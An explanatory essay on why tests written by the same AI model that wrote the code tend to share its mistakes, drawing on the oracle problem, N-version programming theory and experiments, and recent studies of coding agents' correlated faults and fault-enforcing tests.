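# Independent verification when AI writes both code and its tests

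## What a test suite can and cannot show

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its output with the expected output. AI models now write a large share of new code, and a model that writes code will often write the tests too, in the same session and from the same interpretation of the task. If the model misunderstood the task, the code and the tests can contain the same mistake, and the tests then pass on faulty code. Independent verification is meant to prevent this by checking the code against something that does not share its errors.

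A specification is a statement of what a program should do. It can be written in mathematical logic, but more often it is a few sentences, some examples or a request typed into a chat window. The implementation is the code that a person or a model writes to meet the specification. A mistake in that code is a fault, and a wrong result on some input is a failure. A program can contain a fault for years without failing if nobody gives it an input that triggers the fault.

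Every test has an input and a test oracle, which determines the right result for that input and is usually an expected value written into the test. The computer scientist William Howden, who introduced the term in 1978, wrote in 1981 that testing requires an "external mechanism" for checking output, in a passage that the testing website DevelopSense reproduces. His examples include tables, hand-calculated values and informal descriptions of the design, all of which come from outside the program. Most of the trouble with AI-written tests begins when the expected value comes from the program itself.

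### The price of a parcel

Suppose the specification says that a parcel costs $5 to send if it weighs 20 kg or less, and $9 if it is heavier. The program returns 5 if the weight is less than 20, and 9 otherwise. The condition should have been "less than or equal to". The program gives the right price at every weight except exactly 20 kg, where it returns $9 instead of $5.

Here are three test suites for this program, with the result of each on the faulty code and on a corrected version.

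| Suite | Weights and expected prices | On the faulty code | On the corrected code | Coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 kg: $5; 30 kg: $9 | passes | passes | 100% |
| B | as A, plus 20 kg: $9 | passes | fails | 100% |
| C | as A, plus 20 kg: $5 | fails | passes | 100% |

Suite A passes because neither of its tests triggers the fault. A test triggers a fault when it runs an input on which the faulty code behaves differently from correct code, whether or not the test detects the difference. Here the only such input is 20 kg, which is one possible input in thirty if parcels come in whole kilograms from 1 to 30, and one in thirty thousand if the scale reads in grams.

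Suite B does trigger the fault, but it passes anyway because its expected price at 20 kg is the same wrong price that the program returns. To detect a fault, a test must fail on the faulty code and pass on correct code, as the 20 kg test in suite C does. The 20 kg test in suite B passes on the faulty code and fails on correct code, which makes it a fault-enforcing test. Such a test is arguably worse than no test. If a developer later rereads the specification and corrects the condition, suite A's results don't change, but the 20 kg test in suite B starts to fail, and a developer who trusts the tests will undo the repair. Several research groups have measured how often AI models write tests of this kind.

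A milder failure is a test that triggers a fault but checks too little to detect it. For example, a test could run the program at 20 kg and verify only that it does not crash. That test passes on both the faulty and the corrected code, so it neither detects the fault nor enforces the faulty behavior.

The last column of the table is the awkward one. Coverage is the share of code lines or branches that a test suite runs, whatever the suite checks about them. The parcel program has two branches. The 10 kg test runs the cheap one and the 30 kg test runs the expensive one, so suite A already reaches 100 percent, and a third test can add nothing to the figure. One could delete every expected price from all three suites and coverage would stay at 100 percent. A low figure is informative, since no test can trigger a fault in code that no test runs. A high one says rather little. (A stricter measure,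 the mutation score, is the share of small deliberate changes to the code that make at least one test fail.)

This matters for comparisons of AI-written and human-written tests, because many of them use coverage. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage before and after 531 commits (saved sets of changes) that added tests to three open-source projects, and found comparable gains from AI-written and human-written tests. In a wider sample, the AI-written tests had more assertions (lines that compare an actual result with an expected one). The median was two per test, against one for human-written tests. But suites B and C have the same number of assertions. Yoshimoto and colleagues leave open whether the extra assertions catch more faults, and name mutation testing as the way to find out.

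### The oracle problem

Choosing test inputs is easier than determining the correct outputs. A short loop can generate every weight from 1 to 40 kg, but it doesn't determine what a 20 kg parcel should cost. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard treatment of this difficulty, defines the oracle problem as the challenge of telling a system's correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour, given an input. By then, researchers had worked on generating inputs automatically for nearly four decades, with a good deal of success, but those advances had not improved the checking of results.

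Their definitions let us say exactly what is wrong with suite B. They imagine a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. A real oracle is sound if the ground truth accepts everything the oracle accepts, and complete if the oracle accepts everything the ground truth accepts. At 20 kg, the oracle in suite B accepts $9, so it is unsound, and rejects $5, so it is also incomplete. The test that looks only for a crash accepts both prices, so it is complete at that weight but unsound. The expected price in suite C is sound and complete there, but we can say so only because the example is tiny and the specification clear, and outside trivial cases nobody has the ground truth to compare with.

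So testers make do with substitutes. Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the substitute they studied:

- 317 concerned oracles taken from a formal specification.
- 245 concerned oracles derived from something else, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program.
- 76 concerned implicit oracles, which catch only obvious trouble such as a crash.
- 56 concerned ways of coping with no automatic oracle at all.

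Formal specifications are rare and go out of date quickly, and ordinary documentation is often partial and ambiguous. When these sources are not enough, Barr and colleagues wrote, the final source of information about correct behavior is a person who knows what the program is for.

A language model can read the sentence about parcels and write down a price for 20 kg, which is an improvement over a tool that only generates inputs. The price is another derived oracle, and its soundness depends on whether the model read the sentence correctly.

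### Recorded behaviour and intended behaviour

Running the program and copying its output is another way to get an expected value, and it is quicker than reading the specification. With the faulty parcel program, this gives $9 at 20 kg, and the resulting test suite is suite B.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the test is for. A regression test records present behaviour so that a later change cannot alter it by accident. For that purpose $9 is a good expected value, because the test will fail if somebody breaks the expensive branch. A test of intended behaviour states what the specification requires, and for that purpose $9 is wrong. But both tests consist of the same line of code, which asserts that the price at 20 kg equals 9, and a reader cannot tell from that line whether the 9 came from the specification or from the program.

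Regression testing, as Barr and colleagues point out, implicitly uses the old version of a program as the oracle for its existing behaviour. This is reasonable when a developer reorganises working code and wants the results to stay the same, but it fails wherever the old version had a fault. It also needs care when the requirements change. Suppose the carrier raises the limit for the cheap price from 20 to 25 kg. Every test in suite C still passes on the outdated code, because 10, 20 and 30 kg cost the same under both rules. Coding agents (AI models with tools that edit files, run programs and act on the results over many steps) appear to handle this situation poorly. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which three such agents could repair failing tests. The agents did worst on tests that still passed but no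 longer checked the updated behaviour, because they relied on failing tests to prompt them to act.

Some old evidence suggests that a person looking over a list of recorded values may not catch the wrong ones. A tool called Daikon runs a program many times and keeps the general rules about its behaviour that no run violated. Applied to the parcel program, such a tool could well infer that any parcel of 20 kg or more costs $9. Barr and colleagues describe a study by Staats and colleagues in which people sorting Daikon's rules for Java programs failed to catch half of the incorrect ones. Those rules presumably seemed plausible because they were true of the code.

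### How much of the code and the tests AI writes

The highest figures for code come from the AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, puts the figure at 90 percent by November. AI companies are not typical employers of programmers, and these percentages measure only the quantity of code.

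JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). It asked how they had produced the previous month's code for work. On average, they attributed about 47 percent to coding agents alone, 38 percent to themselves with some AI assistance and 27 percent to themselves unaided. These figures are self-reported and rough, and they add up to 112 percent because JetBrains averaged the midpoints of broad answer brackets.

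The share of tests written by AI is harder to measure. Yoshimoto and colleagues examined 2,232 commits that added tests in ten projects, all chosen for their high AI test activity, and found that AI had written all of the new tests in 16.4 percent of the commits. The share ranged from 1.9 percent in a Microsoft project with 608 contributors to 100 percent in a project with five. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) covered a broader set of repositories that were not chosen for AI testing, in which agents made 7 percent of the commits that touched tests. Both figures are probably too low by now, since 40 percent of the contributions involving agents in Milanese and colleagues' sample, which runs from January 2025 to April 2026, date from the last two months.

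That sample also gives the best indication of how often agents' contributions include tests. It consists of 114,134 merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted) from 391 Java repositories. Among those with detectable agent involvement, 60.1 percent changed test code, against 59.4 percent of the rest. This comparison is a little misleading because projects differ in how much they test and how much they use agents. When Milanese and colleagues compared contributions of equal size within the same repository, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times higher if an agent had taken part. Agents also added new tests more often than people did, and modified or deleted existing ones less often. Each new test needs a source for its expected value. However, the data do not record who wrote which part of a pull request, so the 60.1 percent figure does not measure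 how often one model wrote both the code and its tests.

### What "independent" can mean

People who recommend independent tests for AI-written code can mean different things. The same model might write the tests in a fresh context, a new session where it does not see the earlier conversation or the code it produced there. Another model or a person might write them instead. Or the expected values might come from another source of truth, such as the carrier's printed price list.

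How much each of these helps depends on how the wrong price got into suite B. If the model copied $9 from the program's output, a fresh context given only the specification removes the cause. If the model tends to misread phrases like "up to and including", a new session will have the same tendency, and a different model or a person may do better. The fault may also lie in the specification. If it had said only that parcels under 20 kg cost $5 and parcels over 20 kg cost $9, a second model and a careful human tester would both have to guess the price at 20 kg, and either might guess the same way as the model that wrote the code. The only way to find the right price would then be to check the price list or ask whoever sets the prices.

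All of these describe how people arrange the work. A tester wants the arrangement to keep errors in the tests from coinciding with errors in the code more often than they would by chance. Errors that coincide more often than that are called correlated errors, and a hypothetical example shows how much they matter. Suppose that whoever writes the code gets the price at 20 kg wrong 10 times in 100, and that whoever writes the 20 kg test does too. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the code and the test are both wrong once in 100 cases, and the test catches nine faults out of ten. It also raises nine false alarms, in which a wrong test fails on correct code and somebody has to work out which of the two is right. Now suppose instead that the test is wrong exactly when the code is wrong. Both authors are as accurate as before, but the test catches no faults. It also never fails, so the pass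 rate rises from 82 percent to 100 percent. The value of the test therefore depends on how often it is wrong when the code is wrong, which neither the pass rate nor each author's accuracy alone can show.

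## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Long before AI models wrote code, engineers were asking how often two authors make the same mistake. The question arose with N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978. In this method, several teams write separate programs for one specification, every program runs on every input, and the system takes the majority result. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

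Makers of aircraft and railway signals found separately written programs attractive. Airbus used them in the A320, A330 and A340, according to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001). Boeing decided against the method for its 777 because it would have restricted conversation between software engineers and system engineers, which also helps guard against errors in the requirements.

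The three-in-a-million figure assumes that the programs' failures are unrelated. Keeping programmers apart prevents copying, but it does not make their programs' failures statistically independent, as a few lines of probability theory can show.

### Inputs that are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine a population of programmers, any of whom could write a program for the specification. For an input x, θ(x) is the share of those programmers whose programs fail on x, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on x. Later writers call θ(x) the difficulty of x.

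Now pick two programmers at random and keep them apart. On a given input x, both programs fail with probability θ(x)², so on any single input the failures are independent. But a program in use meets many inputs, and the chance that both programs fail on a randomly chosen one is the average of θ(x)² over all of them, written E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

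E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be E[θ]². The full expression adds Var(θ), which is positive unless θ has the same value on practically every input. Two separately written programs therefore fail independently only if all inputs are equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

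Suppose θ is 0.1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest. A single program then fails on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of all inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01² = 0.0001 of all inputs. They actually fail together on 0.1² × 0.1 = 0.001, ten times as many. The table compares this case with two others that have the same average failure rate.

| Chance that a random program fails | One program fails | Both of two programs fail | Second fails, given that the first has |
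|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every input | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10% on a tenth of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100% on a hundredth of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 1% | 1% | 100% |

In the last row, a second program doesn't help, because every program fails on the same 1% of inputs. The intuition behind the table is that if the first program fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so the second program is more likely than usual to fail on it too. This can happen even if the programmers have no contact.

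Eckhardt and Lee calculated how this variation in difficulty affects voting. They had no data on how difficulty varies, so they assumed a distribution they considered reasonable, in which a single program fails on about two inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than a tenth of programmers to write a program that fails. With five programs voting, the failure rate falls by about two orders of magnitude, whereas it would fall by more than five orders if the programs failed independently. Getting the rate below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, compared with five if failures were independent. If more than half of programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding programs makes the majority vote on that input more likely to be wrong.

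Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the failure rates life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

### Two methods instead of one

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that come from two different methods of development, such as different languages or design techniques. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the chance that a program from method A and a program from method B both fail is

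E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The extra term is now a covariance. It is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, but it can also be negative. Suppose programs from A fail only on one tenth of the inputs, with probability 0.1 on each, and programs from B do the same on a separate tenth. A program from A and one from B then never fail on the same input, whereas they sometimes would if their failures were independent.

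Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, concede that this may be unlikely in practice for two programs. They were more hopeful about two ways of looking for faults in one program, and had some data from an experiment in which psychologists trained students either to read railway signalling code or to test it. The students then worked on two simulated signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. The results came from 27 readers and 36 testers.

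In the second program, 15 percent of the readers and 94 percent of the testers missed one fault, while 81 percent of the readers and 28 percent of the testers missed another. On average, the readers missed 44.0 percent of the faults and the testers missed 49.3 percent. Multiplying these averages gives an estimate that a reader and a tester together would miss 21.7 percent. Multiplying the two groups' miss rates for each fault and then averaging the results gives 17.9 percent, because faults that were hard for one group to find were often easy for the other. In the first program, the covariance between the two groups' miss rates was slightly positive, so the fault-by-fault estimate was 19.9 percent, compared with 19.4 percent from multiplying the averages.

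The students did not work in pairs, so the joint figures depend on the assumption that a reader and a tester miss any given fault independently. Under that assumption, one reader plus one tester did better than two readers or two testers in both programs.

### From two programs to a program and its tests

Eckhardt and Lee, like Littlewood and Miller, compared programs with other programs. Applying their result to code and its tests takes a short inference, most of which is supplied by Littlewood and colleagues' work on fault finding. They list the faults that a program might contain. Let p be the chance that the author makes a given fault, and m the chance that the tests miss it. The expected number of faults left after testing is the sum of p × m over all possible faults, so it depends mainly on how well the tests catch the faults that this particular author tends to make.

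In an invented example, a model writes 800 parcel programs and gets 160 wrong. It misreads the weight limit in 144 of them and mishandles a missing weight in the other 16. A human tester misses one in eight of the weight-limit faults and seven in eight of the missing-weight faults, and so lets through 18 + 14 = 32 of the 160 faulty programs, or 20 percent. The model's own tests have these two miss rates swapped, because the model tends to misread the limit again when it writes the tests. Averaged over the two kinds of fault, the miss rate is the same for both testers, but the model's tests let through 126 + 2 = 128 faulty programs, or 80 percent.

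A developer wants to know the chance that code is wrong after its tests have passed, and Bayes' rule gives it. Let q be the share of programs that are wrong before testing and M the share of wrong programs that the tests miss, and assume for now that correct code always passes. The programs that pass are the correct ones, a share of 1 − q, and the wrong ones that slip through, a share of q × M. So

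P(wrong, given that the tests pass) = (q × M) / (q × M + 1 − q).

With q at 20 percent, the human tester's suites pass 672 programs, of which 32 (4.8 percent) are wrong. The model's own suites pass 768, of which 128 (16.7 percent) are wrong. A developer would learn nothing from tests that missed every faulty program, because the share of wrong programs among those that pass would stay at 20 percent.

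If wrong tests reject one correct program in ten, the miss rates of 4.8 and 16.7 percent rise to 5.3 and 18.2 percent. None of these rates was measured. The experiments that follow measure how often separate authors' programs fail on the same inputs, which is close to a miss rate.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. The program reads simulated radar data, checks fifteen conditions (most of them geometrical) and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so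 that a shared set would not filter out faults the programs had in common. All 27 then ran on a million random inputs, and a carefully checked 28th program supplied the right answers.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures had been independent. The paper gives a test statistic instead of an expected count, so the 126 is calculated from that statistic. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

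Four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the specification called for comparison at limited precision, which changed the answers in borderline cases. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, yet it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Another fault concerned three points on a straight line. The angle between them can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. How often programs with the same mistake fail together therefore depends on the rest of their code.

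Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults they examined came from unclear wording in the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, which is roughly what Eckhardt and Lee's θ describes.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and ordinary testing may catch mistakes peculiar to one programmer but leave behind misconceptions that many people share. This explanation applies well beyond their students. If it is right, the faults that survive testing are the ones a second programmer is most likely to repeat.

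### The dispute

Avizienis and several of his former students rejected the result. They said the programming had been casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, used six programs in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance was identical.

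Around 1990, Knight and Leveson answered their critics point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their best argument is that researchers should count failures on the same input rather than faults, because a voter compares the programs' outputs, and programs with quite different faults can fail together. The Los Angeles group had published counts of faults but no test of independence. Its specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, so the six programs had little room to differ.

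A larger experiment backed by NASA ran the test on 20 programs from four universities. Knight and Leveson report that its results supported the same conclusion as theirs. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in the experiment, and he and Knight both co-wrote the published version, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). The critics seem to have been wrong on the narrow question of independence.

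Their argument that the method is useful was stronger, and Knight and Leveson had never denied that it could be. In their experiment, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million and a group of three failed on about 40, which is a large improvement. If failures had been independent, the group would have failed on about one. (The 126 coincidences expected under independence, spread over 351 pairs of programs, come to about a third of a failure per pair, and a group of three contains three pairs.) An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

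Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found, using eight programs, that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. Knight and Leveson wrote in the reply that this made sense, because the people preparing the test data are likely to make the same errors that programmers are likely to make. They offered this as an intuition and had no data on the test writers' errors.

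### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Coding agents can now generate a few dozen programs quickly and cheaply, which avoids the slow and expensive work of finding 27 programmers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original Knight–Leveson specification to five agents: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The agents ran 23 models in total, and each model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test. Those 48 programs then ran on the same million random inputs, and their outputs were checked against those of a separately tested reference program.

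Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio of 3.7 is smaller than the tenfold excess among the students, but one very bad program lowers it. That program failed on 10,469 inputs, so its failures would often coincide with others by chance. Without it, the expected number would be about 30, going by the published totals, and most of the observed coincidences would remain. Among the Rust programs alone, Ron and colleagues expected 5 coincidences and found 419. They also found 419 among the Pascal programs and 419 among the Python programs.

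The number recurs because the programs share a fault. Two of the fifteen conditions ask whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs computed the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three. For a flat triangle, the circumcircle is much larger. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the faulty code wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

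Models from different vendors made this mistake, in all three languages. Eighty-seven pairs of programs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, and so did 81 pairs of programs in different languages. The acceptance test was poorly suited to catching these faults, because a fault that appears on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92 percent chance of going undetected in 200 random tests, even when every expected value is right.

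Ron and colleagues trace much of the overlap to weak or ambiguous parts of the specification. This explanation is persuasive for two conditions about angles, where two formulas that agree in exact arithmetic disagree under the limited-precision comparison that the specification requires. The circumcircle mistake looks more like a geometry error, since "fits inside a circle" has a clear meaning. Shared training data, which they list as a confounder, may also contribute. The specification has been in print since 1986, so some of the models may have seen other people's solutions, including wrong ones.

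The experiment compared programs with each other and did not study tests. Testing is easier in one respect, because anyone who draws the flat triangle above can see that it fits, without knowing any algorithm. But the tester has to think of a flat triangle first, and an author who thought of that case would probably have written the correct code.

Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took the majority result in each.

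| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
| Failures of the worst | 10,469 | 419 |

The researchers call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The fall in the mean slightly overstates the benefit, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program mean of 387, and any two decent programs will outvote it. Without that program, the single-program mean would be about 173. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on less than one input per million.

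Almost all the failures that remain after voting come from the shared fault. The published averages match what would happen if about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A group of three fails on those inputs whenever it contains two or more of the 18, which happens in 31 percent of groups. With groups of five, this would fall only to about 27 percent, so adding programs reduces failures very slowly. If more than half of the programs had shared the fault, adding programs would have made the vote fail more often, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

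Choosing a better model to write the programs would have prevented more failures. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance test failed on any of the million inputs. However, each model had only one attempt per language, so a second run could give different results.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single specification is weak evidence about programming in general. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, each with a precise statement and a single correct behaviour. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages with three prompt styles, five times per combination, for a total of roughly 200,000 programs. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41 percent that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on about ten ordinary inputs and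 twenty edge cases per problem, such as the largest input the problem allows, and took the expected results from human-written solutions. Like Ron and colleagues, they compared code with code and did not measure how well the models could write tests for one another's programs.

Z measures how far the number of tests that two programs both fail differs from chance. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, chance alone gives F₁ × F₂ / T shared failures on average. Z is the observed number minus this average, divided by the standard deviation of shared failures under chance, √(F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))). It is 0 when the observed number equals the chance average and positive when it is larger.

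If two programs each fail 3 out of 10 tests, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Z, the number of standard deviations above that average, is about 0.1 if they share one failure, 1.6 if they share two, and 3.0 if they share all three. Because the calculation accounts for how many tests each program fails, two poor programs do not get a high Z merely for failing often.

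The mean Z was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures coincide more on edge cases. This is probably true, but Z is also higher partly because there were more edge-case tests. Z equals the standard correlation between the two programs' failures multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so the same correlation gives a larger Z when there are more tests. With about ten ordinary tests and 21 edge cases per problem, these means correspond very roughly to correlations of 0.7 and 0.8.

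The chance figure also assumes that all tests are equally hard, as Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge. Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that tests of unequal difficulty will produce a positive Z even between programs whose authors have nothing else in common. So Z cannot distinguish two models' shared tendency to make certain mistakes from the effect of hard tests. The distinction doesn't matter for voting, since the programs fail together either way.

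Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes. The chance of passing every test for a problem averaged 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for votes among three and 0.91 for votes among five. They divided each gain over single programs by the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

| Programs in the vote | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
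|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helps most, and changing the prompt hardly helps, even though one of the prompts explicitly asked for an unconventional solution. Rewording the request to the same model therefore seems unlikely to produce an independent second program. But even with different models, more than half of the possible gain is lost, and models also tend to give the same wrong answers on general question benchmarks.

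Some pairs of models did better than the average. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least overlap, with a mean Z of 0.80, and votes among their programs achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. But as with Codex, the best single author did better than the vote. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, passed every test 97 percent of the time, while GPT-OSS alone did so 98 percent of the time.

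Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest frontier models, and some of the twelve they tested, such as Claude 3 Haiku, were already old. Stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, so newer models might do better together, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs. Nogueira and colleagues also removed problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed, so the failure rates do not describe everyday work. But contest problems are unusually clear, and vaguer specifications would give authors more chances to make the same wrong guess.

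Counting shared failures can also miss shared faults. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems. In one problem, which involved checking whether values on a grid are connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these programs had the same fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the dimensions of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. This fault made different programs fail on different inputs, so the overlap statistic overstated how independent their authors' reasoning had been.

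## How an error in the code is copied into its tests

The programmers in those experiments made the same mistakes without seeing one another's work. A model that writes tests just after writing code can repeat its mistakes more directly, because the code is part of the text it works from.

### From the code to the expected price

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every earlier token in its context can change the probability of the next. In a coding session the context contains the user's request, the code the model has written and whatever the user asks for next. With the parcel program, the error reaches the tests in four steps:

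1. The user asks for the parcel function.
2. The model writes the faulty "less than" condition, and this line joins the context.
3. The user asks for tests, and the model picks the weights 10, 20 and 30 kg, which are good choices.
4. The model has to write an expected price for each weight. At 20 kg the request implies $5 and the code implies $9. If the model follows the code, the result is suite B.

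The model may have understood the request. The wrong condition could be a slip that the same model would avoid nine times in ten, but once the model copies it into the tests, the code and the tests share the error.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives a real example from a Java library. One method is supposed to report that two pieces of text are equal if they have the same contents, even if Java stores them as different types. The faulty version returned "false" for "abc" stored as two different types. A model asked to write tests for this version wrote one that expected "false".

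Zhao and colleagues also looked for the effect in the probabilities that three open models assigned to tests. They scored tests that enforce a fault and tests that detect it, first with the faulty code in the context and then with the corrected code. The score is the average log probability per token, so values nearer zero mean more probable text. For DeepSeek-V3, replacing the faulty code with the corrected code lowered the average for fault-enforcing tests from −1.21 to −1.31 and raised it for fault-detecting tests from −1.30 to −1.23. Over a test of 50 tokens, a difference of 0.1 makes the whole test about 150 times more likely. The averages for the other two models shifted in the same directions.

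### Tests written with and without the code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how many faults escape in this way. They used five models and three collections of Python tasks: HumanEval+ (164 short problems), MBPP (974 introductory problems) and BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks that are more realistic and draw on 139 software libraries). Each task has a description, a correct reference program and reference tests.

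To get faulty programs, the researchers had each model write ten solutions per task, at a setting that makes the answers vary. They kept solutions that gave a wrong output on at least one reference test, and threw out those that crashed or failed more than half of the tests. From the rest, they kept the one solution per task that failed the fewest tests. This left programs that are wrong but give the right answer on most inputs.

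The models then wrote tests for these programs. If a test suite did not compile, the model received the error and tried again. Many tools also return failing tests to the model, but Konstantinou and colleagues did not, since a failing test may have found the fault. They treated the reference program as correct when counting detected faults.

Tests written from the description alone detected about 25 percent of the faults, compared with about 14 percent for tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation. The table shows this gap for each model in percentage points, along with the gaps for other prompts that included the code.

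| Model | Description and code | Summary of the code first | Chain of thought | Chain of verification | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
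| Average | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

Every gap favours the description alone, and every one is statistically significant. The paper prints them with plain percent signs, which makes them easy to misread. A fall from 25 to 14 percent is 11 percentage points, but it means that 44 percent of the faults the tests would have caught now get through. (The averages in the table come from the per-model figures. For the last column Konstantinou and colleagues print 11.7, and for chain of thought 13.4.)

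When the models were given the code without any description, detection was only 1.9 points lower than with both, and the difference was not significant for any model. So once a model has the code, a correct description of the task adds almost nothing to detection, even though the right answers follow from the description.

Prompts that asked for more careful work did not close the gap. Chain-of-thought prompts had the model reason about the expected behaviour before writing the tests, and chain-of-verification prompts had it write the tests first and then answer questions meant to expose mistakes. Models with built-in reasoning did no better. In the same-conversation setting, the gap was almost equal for GPT-5-mini, which used reasoning, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did not.

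### Right inputs, wrong expected values

Test count and coverage don't seem to explain why tests detect fewer faults when the model has the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain of verification and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Coverage was between 95 and 99 percent for every model, both with the description alone and in the same-conversation setting.

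Tests written from the description alone had the highest detection rates but often the lowest fault-triggering rates. So the tests from models that had the code often ran more of the inputs on which the faulty program goes wrong, but missed the errors. Suite B fails in the same way. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected values directly, so this is an inference, though I can't see what else would fit their numbers.

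It also makes sense that code would help a tester choose inputs but hurt when the tester works out the expected values. From a condition that mentions 20, a tester can see that inputs around 20 are worth testing, but the code is a bad source for the expected price. A tool could perhaps take its inputs from the code and its expected values from the description, as long as whatever writes the expected values never receives the code.

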